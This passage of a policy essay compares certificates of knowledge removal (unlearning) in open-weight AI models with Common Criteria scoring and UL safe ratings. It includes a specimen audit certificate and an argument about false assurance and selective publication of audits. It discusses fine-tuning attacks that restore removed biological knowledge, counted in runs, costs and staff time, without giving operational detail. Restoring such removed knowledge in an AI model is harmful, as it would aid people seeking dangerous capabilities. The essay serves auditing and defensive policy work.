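| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | 216 H100s, specialised: 4 | 216 H100s, specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 29, Beyond High | 8, Basic | 0, Basic |

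Some of these scores depend on judgement. Common Criteria counts hundreds of linked PCs as specialised equipment, so 216 rented processors seem to belong there too. An evaluator who considered them expensive enough to count as custom-made would add three points, raising the second team to Enhanced-Basic. The table has no line for training data, which could be one of the attacker's largest costs. According to the manual, its values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for different technologies, so a scheme for AI models could add a line for data.

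With 29 points, the first team is stronger than any attacker the scheme certifies against, so an evaluator who knew about the team's attack could still pass the model at the highest level. Once the team publishes its settings, the same attack is rated Basic and the model fails at every level.

The *Vulnerability Assessment Guide*, which Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) wrote for an older version of the scheme, gives a smaller example of this drop. An expert who spends up to two weeks adapting a public tool scores 12 points, while an experienced person who downloads a tool that already works scores 3.

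An auditor could show the drop by giving two scores. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), slides from an industry body for secure chips and devices, describes a smartcard version of the scheme that scores finding an attack separately from using it. An auditor who restores knowledge could likewise report what the first success took and what repeating it would take.

An attack on published weights always scores zero for window of opportunity, and usually zero for knowledge of the product. If the model is small enough to fit on one rented processor, equipment also scores zero, so only time and expertise add points. An attack by a single expert would have to take more than four months to be rated High.

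### What a safe rating covers

Ratings for burglary-resistant safes are simpler. UL, an American safety-testing organisation, issues them under its standard UL 687. The classes differ in the tools used, the time allowed and the surfaces attacked, according to the standard's scope as reproduced on a dealer's page, KL Security's *UL 687 Burglary Safe*. A TL-15 safe has withstood tools on its door and front face for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe for 30. "X6" means that the testers attacked all six sides. TRTL classes add cutting torches, and the TXTL class adds explosives.

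Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification* defines a successful attack on a TL-15 safe as opening the door or cutting a six-square-inch hole through the door or front, and describes the safe's protection as "limited".

The testers have some advantages over a burglar. Another dealer, Safe and Vault Store, says the testers have the manufacturing blueprints and can take the safe apart before the test to see how it works. The clock runs only while a tool is on the safe. UL 1037, a related standard for home gun safes and similar containers, also specifies the team. Intertek's *UL 1037* says the second attack level allows two experienced operators ten minutes of working time with a list of permitted tools.

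KL Security describes TL-15 as a "15-man-minute" test, while Security Safe Store describes it as 15 minutes of working time. If two people work at once, 15 man-minutes last only seven and a half minutes. In a model's certificate, "40 days of work" is similarly ambiguous because it could mean one person's time or a whole team's.

Ratings for safes exclude attacks stronger than the ones tested. A TL-30 rating doesn't cover attacks that last longer than 30 minutes or use a cutting torch. UL's standard for vault doors, as reproduced by the manufacturer Lasting Safe, says its requirements "do not cover attacks with the burning bar (thermal lance) or explosives". A certificate of knowledge removal could list the attacks not tried just as briefly.

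### Where copied weights differ

A safe only has to delay a burglar until a guard or the police arrive, so 30 minutes can be enough, but nobody interrupts a person who is retraining a downloaded model at home. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) separates forced, covert and surreptitious ways of opening a safe. This distinction hardly matters for a copied model, because the developer can't see any attack on it. Unlike a burglar, who leaves a damaged safe behind after a failed attempt, the attacker can also reload the original file and start again.

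Opening one safe also doesn't open the others. GlobalPlatform warns in its slides that for connected devices "scaling of attacks is catastrophic", because an attack can spread from one device to many, but adds that manufacturers often patch these devices regularly. An attack on published weights can also spread, since one restored copy can supply everyone, but the developer can't update the copies people already have.

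For an auditor, the most important difference from UL's safe testing is that a model's attacker has more staff and time than the auditor. The audit result may therefore be too favourable, even if the auditor has inside information such as the removed documents. UL's rating is probably cautious, because its testers know more about the safe than most burglars do.

### A specimen certificate

The following certificate is for an invented model with 7 billion parameters. It is closer in form to a rating for safes than to a Common Criteria level, because a list of what the auditor did is harder to misread than a grade.

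> This certificate covers Example-7B, version 1.2 (weights fingerprint 9f3c71e0). Between 4 January and 26 February 2027, the auditor ran six kinds of fine-tuning attack, 50 runs each, using 10,200 H100-hours. The best run raised the score on 400 unpublished biology questions from 27% to 33%. The limit, set beforehand, was 40%. The model scored 61% before unlearning, and the same attacks raised a weakly unlearned copy's score to 58%. Three fine-tuning specialists worked 40 days each, without a biologist, using published papers and the developer's removed documents. The auditor did not test model merging, documents supplied in the prompt or runs longer than 34 GPU-hours. The attacker chosen for this release has ten times the auditor's staff time and may restore more of the removed knowledge. The certificate is due for review on 26 August 2027.

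With 400 questions, chance can move a score by about five points in either direction, and the best result is below the limit by more than that. The weakly unlearned copy scored 58% after the attacks, so the attacks work on at least one kind of removal.

If the auditor chose settings at random and all 50 runs of one kind of attack failed, that is good evidence only that fewer than about 6% of that attack's settings work. The certificate would be misleading if it gave only the total of 300 runs, because readers might conclude that the figure was below 1%.

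Common Criteria points also show how far the auditor falls short of the attacker. The auditor's eight weeks of work in one field of expertise score 13 points, not counting inside information. An attacker with ten specialists from two fields working for six months scores 25, which is three bands higher.

### When the certificate lapses

The specimen's account of what happened in January and February 2027 will remain true, but the conclusion that an attacker would find the knowledge hard to restore goes out of date. IPA warns that an attack takes less capability once hardware improves or a new tool appears, and tells evaluators to use current information instead of relying on past evaluations.

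Ratings for burglary-resistant safes go out of date more slowly than certificates for AI models. The edition of UL 687, Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes*, that is listed as current dates from 2011, and its status as a national standard was reaffirmed in 2020. In AI, a new attack can make a certificate unreliable within months, so the certificate needs a review date and a list of events that would end it sooner.

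A fall in prices is one such event. If the cost of attacks falls threefold a year, the specimen's $29,000 of computing will cost about $16,500 by its review date, six months after the tests. The auditor could let the certificate lapse once the price halves. It should also withdraw the certificate as soon as anyone restores more than the limit, even if the attack cost far more than the audit, because other people may be able to copy the result cheaply. If a new kind of attack works on a similar model, the auditor could suspend the certificate until it has tried that attack. The weight-rewriting method that appeared in October 2026 would have been a good reason to suspend certificates for filtered models.

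A lapsed certificate can still affect later decisions, even though published weights can't be recalled. If the developer plans to use the same removal method on a larger model, a regulator could refuse to accept the old evidence for it. A lapse has the greatest effect during a staged release, when a limited group has access but the developer hasn't yet published the weights and can still keep them private.

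Hosting companies can also respond by withdrawing a model from service, which Casper and colleagues say can make it much less accessible even though existing copies remain. How much this helps depends on the model's size. Even compressed to one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill about 13 H100s, so many users depend on a company to run it. A model with 7 billion parameters runs on a single processor, so removing it from the main websites would mostly inconvenience new users.

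The effect on liability depends on each country's law. A company that keeps distributing a model after the certificate lapses would find it harder to argue that it reasonably relied on the audit. But Casper and colleagues point out that several parties may modify and redistribute an open-weight model, often in different countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for harm. A public record of when each certificate lapsed would at least show what a distributor could have known.

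Announcing that a certificate has lapsed tells attackers which models have become easier to attack, so the auditor could give the developer and the main hosts a few days' notice before publishing, and leave the details of the attack out of the announcement.

### The dispute over false assurance

Critics can argue that bounded certificates give false assurance and that auditors should report only failures. A successful attack shows that the model still has the knowledge, but an attack may fail because the auditor searched poorly, so less competent auditors will pass more models. Readers may also forget the 34 GPU-hour limit and remember only that the model was "certified".

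Supporters can answer that somebody has to decide whether to release the model, and that a stated bound is more useful than silence. If auditors publish only failures, silence could mean that a model survived 300 attacks or that nobody tested it.

A simple calculation helps to test both positions. Call a removal weak if the chosen attacker could restore more than the limit. Let w be the probability that it is weak before the audit, and d the probability that the auditor would detect a weak one. If a sound removal always passes, the probability that the removal is weak after a pass is

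w(1 − d) / (w(1 − d) + 1 − w).

| Chance that the auditor detects a weak removal | Chance it is weak after a pass, if 50% before | Chance it is weak after a pass, if 80% before |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 78% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 9% | 29% |

The 80% column is probably more realistic for unlearning, because many defences have failed when outsiders tested them. In that column, a pass from an auditor with a 10% chance of detecting weakness lowers the probability of weakness by only two points. Critics are right that treating such a pass as clearance would be a serious mistake.

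But the absence of a published failure is weaker evidence of successful removal than a pass from a moderately good auditor. Suppose that only one model in ten is audited, and that auditors detect half of all weak removals and publish only failures. A model with no published failure then has a 79% chance of weak removal, compared with 67% for a model with a published pass.

That advantage disappears if developers can choose which audits to publish. A developer that has a weak removal and hires five such auditors has a 97% chance of at least one pass, assuming their results are independent. If it publishes only that pass, the probability that the removal is weak returns to about 79%. This is the best argument against certificates, but registering every audit before it starts and publishing all the results can address it.

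The detection rate d is also hard to know. A regulator could estimate it by secretly including copies with known weaknesses among the models it sends to an auditor. The estimate would probably be too high, because new weaknesses are harder to find than known ones.

Much of the remaining dispute is about the label. A safe's rating, such as TL-15, includes the time in its name, so a shop can't advertise the rating without stating the time. An auditor could similarly call its document a "300-run, 34-GPU-hour test report" and avoid the words "certified" and "safe". Critics would still have reason to worry about careless readers, but less reason to want the results withheld.

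### A pass from an auditor weaker than the attacker

A regulator should treat passes and failures differently. If a small auditor restores the knowledge, a well-funded attacker almost certainly can too, so the regulator should accept the failure without qualification. It should accept a pass only as evidence against attackers no stronger than the auditor, and only for the kinds of attack the auditor tried. Under Common Criteria, an evaluator who has tested a product only against Enhanced-Basic attack potential can't certify that it resists High. A regulator that requires the specimen model to withstand ten specialists for six months should record that the developer has not yet met that requirement.

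The regulator then has to decide on the release on other grounds. It could assume that an attacker will restore the knowledge and ask how much harm the restored model could do. If the restored model would add little to what people can already get from other models, the release may be acceptable whatever the audit's result. If it would seriously help someone build a biological weapon, a pass from an auditor much weaker than the attacker shouldn't change a decision to refuse. In less clear cases, a pass could justify a staged release while the developer pays for a larger audit.

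Neither the British nor the American institute has the power to enforce such a rule. An obvious objection is that few auditors will ever match a well-funded attacker, so the rule could block the most capable open-weight models indefinitely. That would hinder outside researchers, who depend on open weights to study how advanced models work. A government might reasonably decide that the benefits of release justify the risk, but it should then say openly that it accepts the risk, rather than cite a certificate from an auditor that could not test for it.
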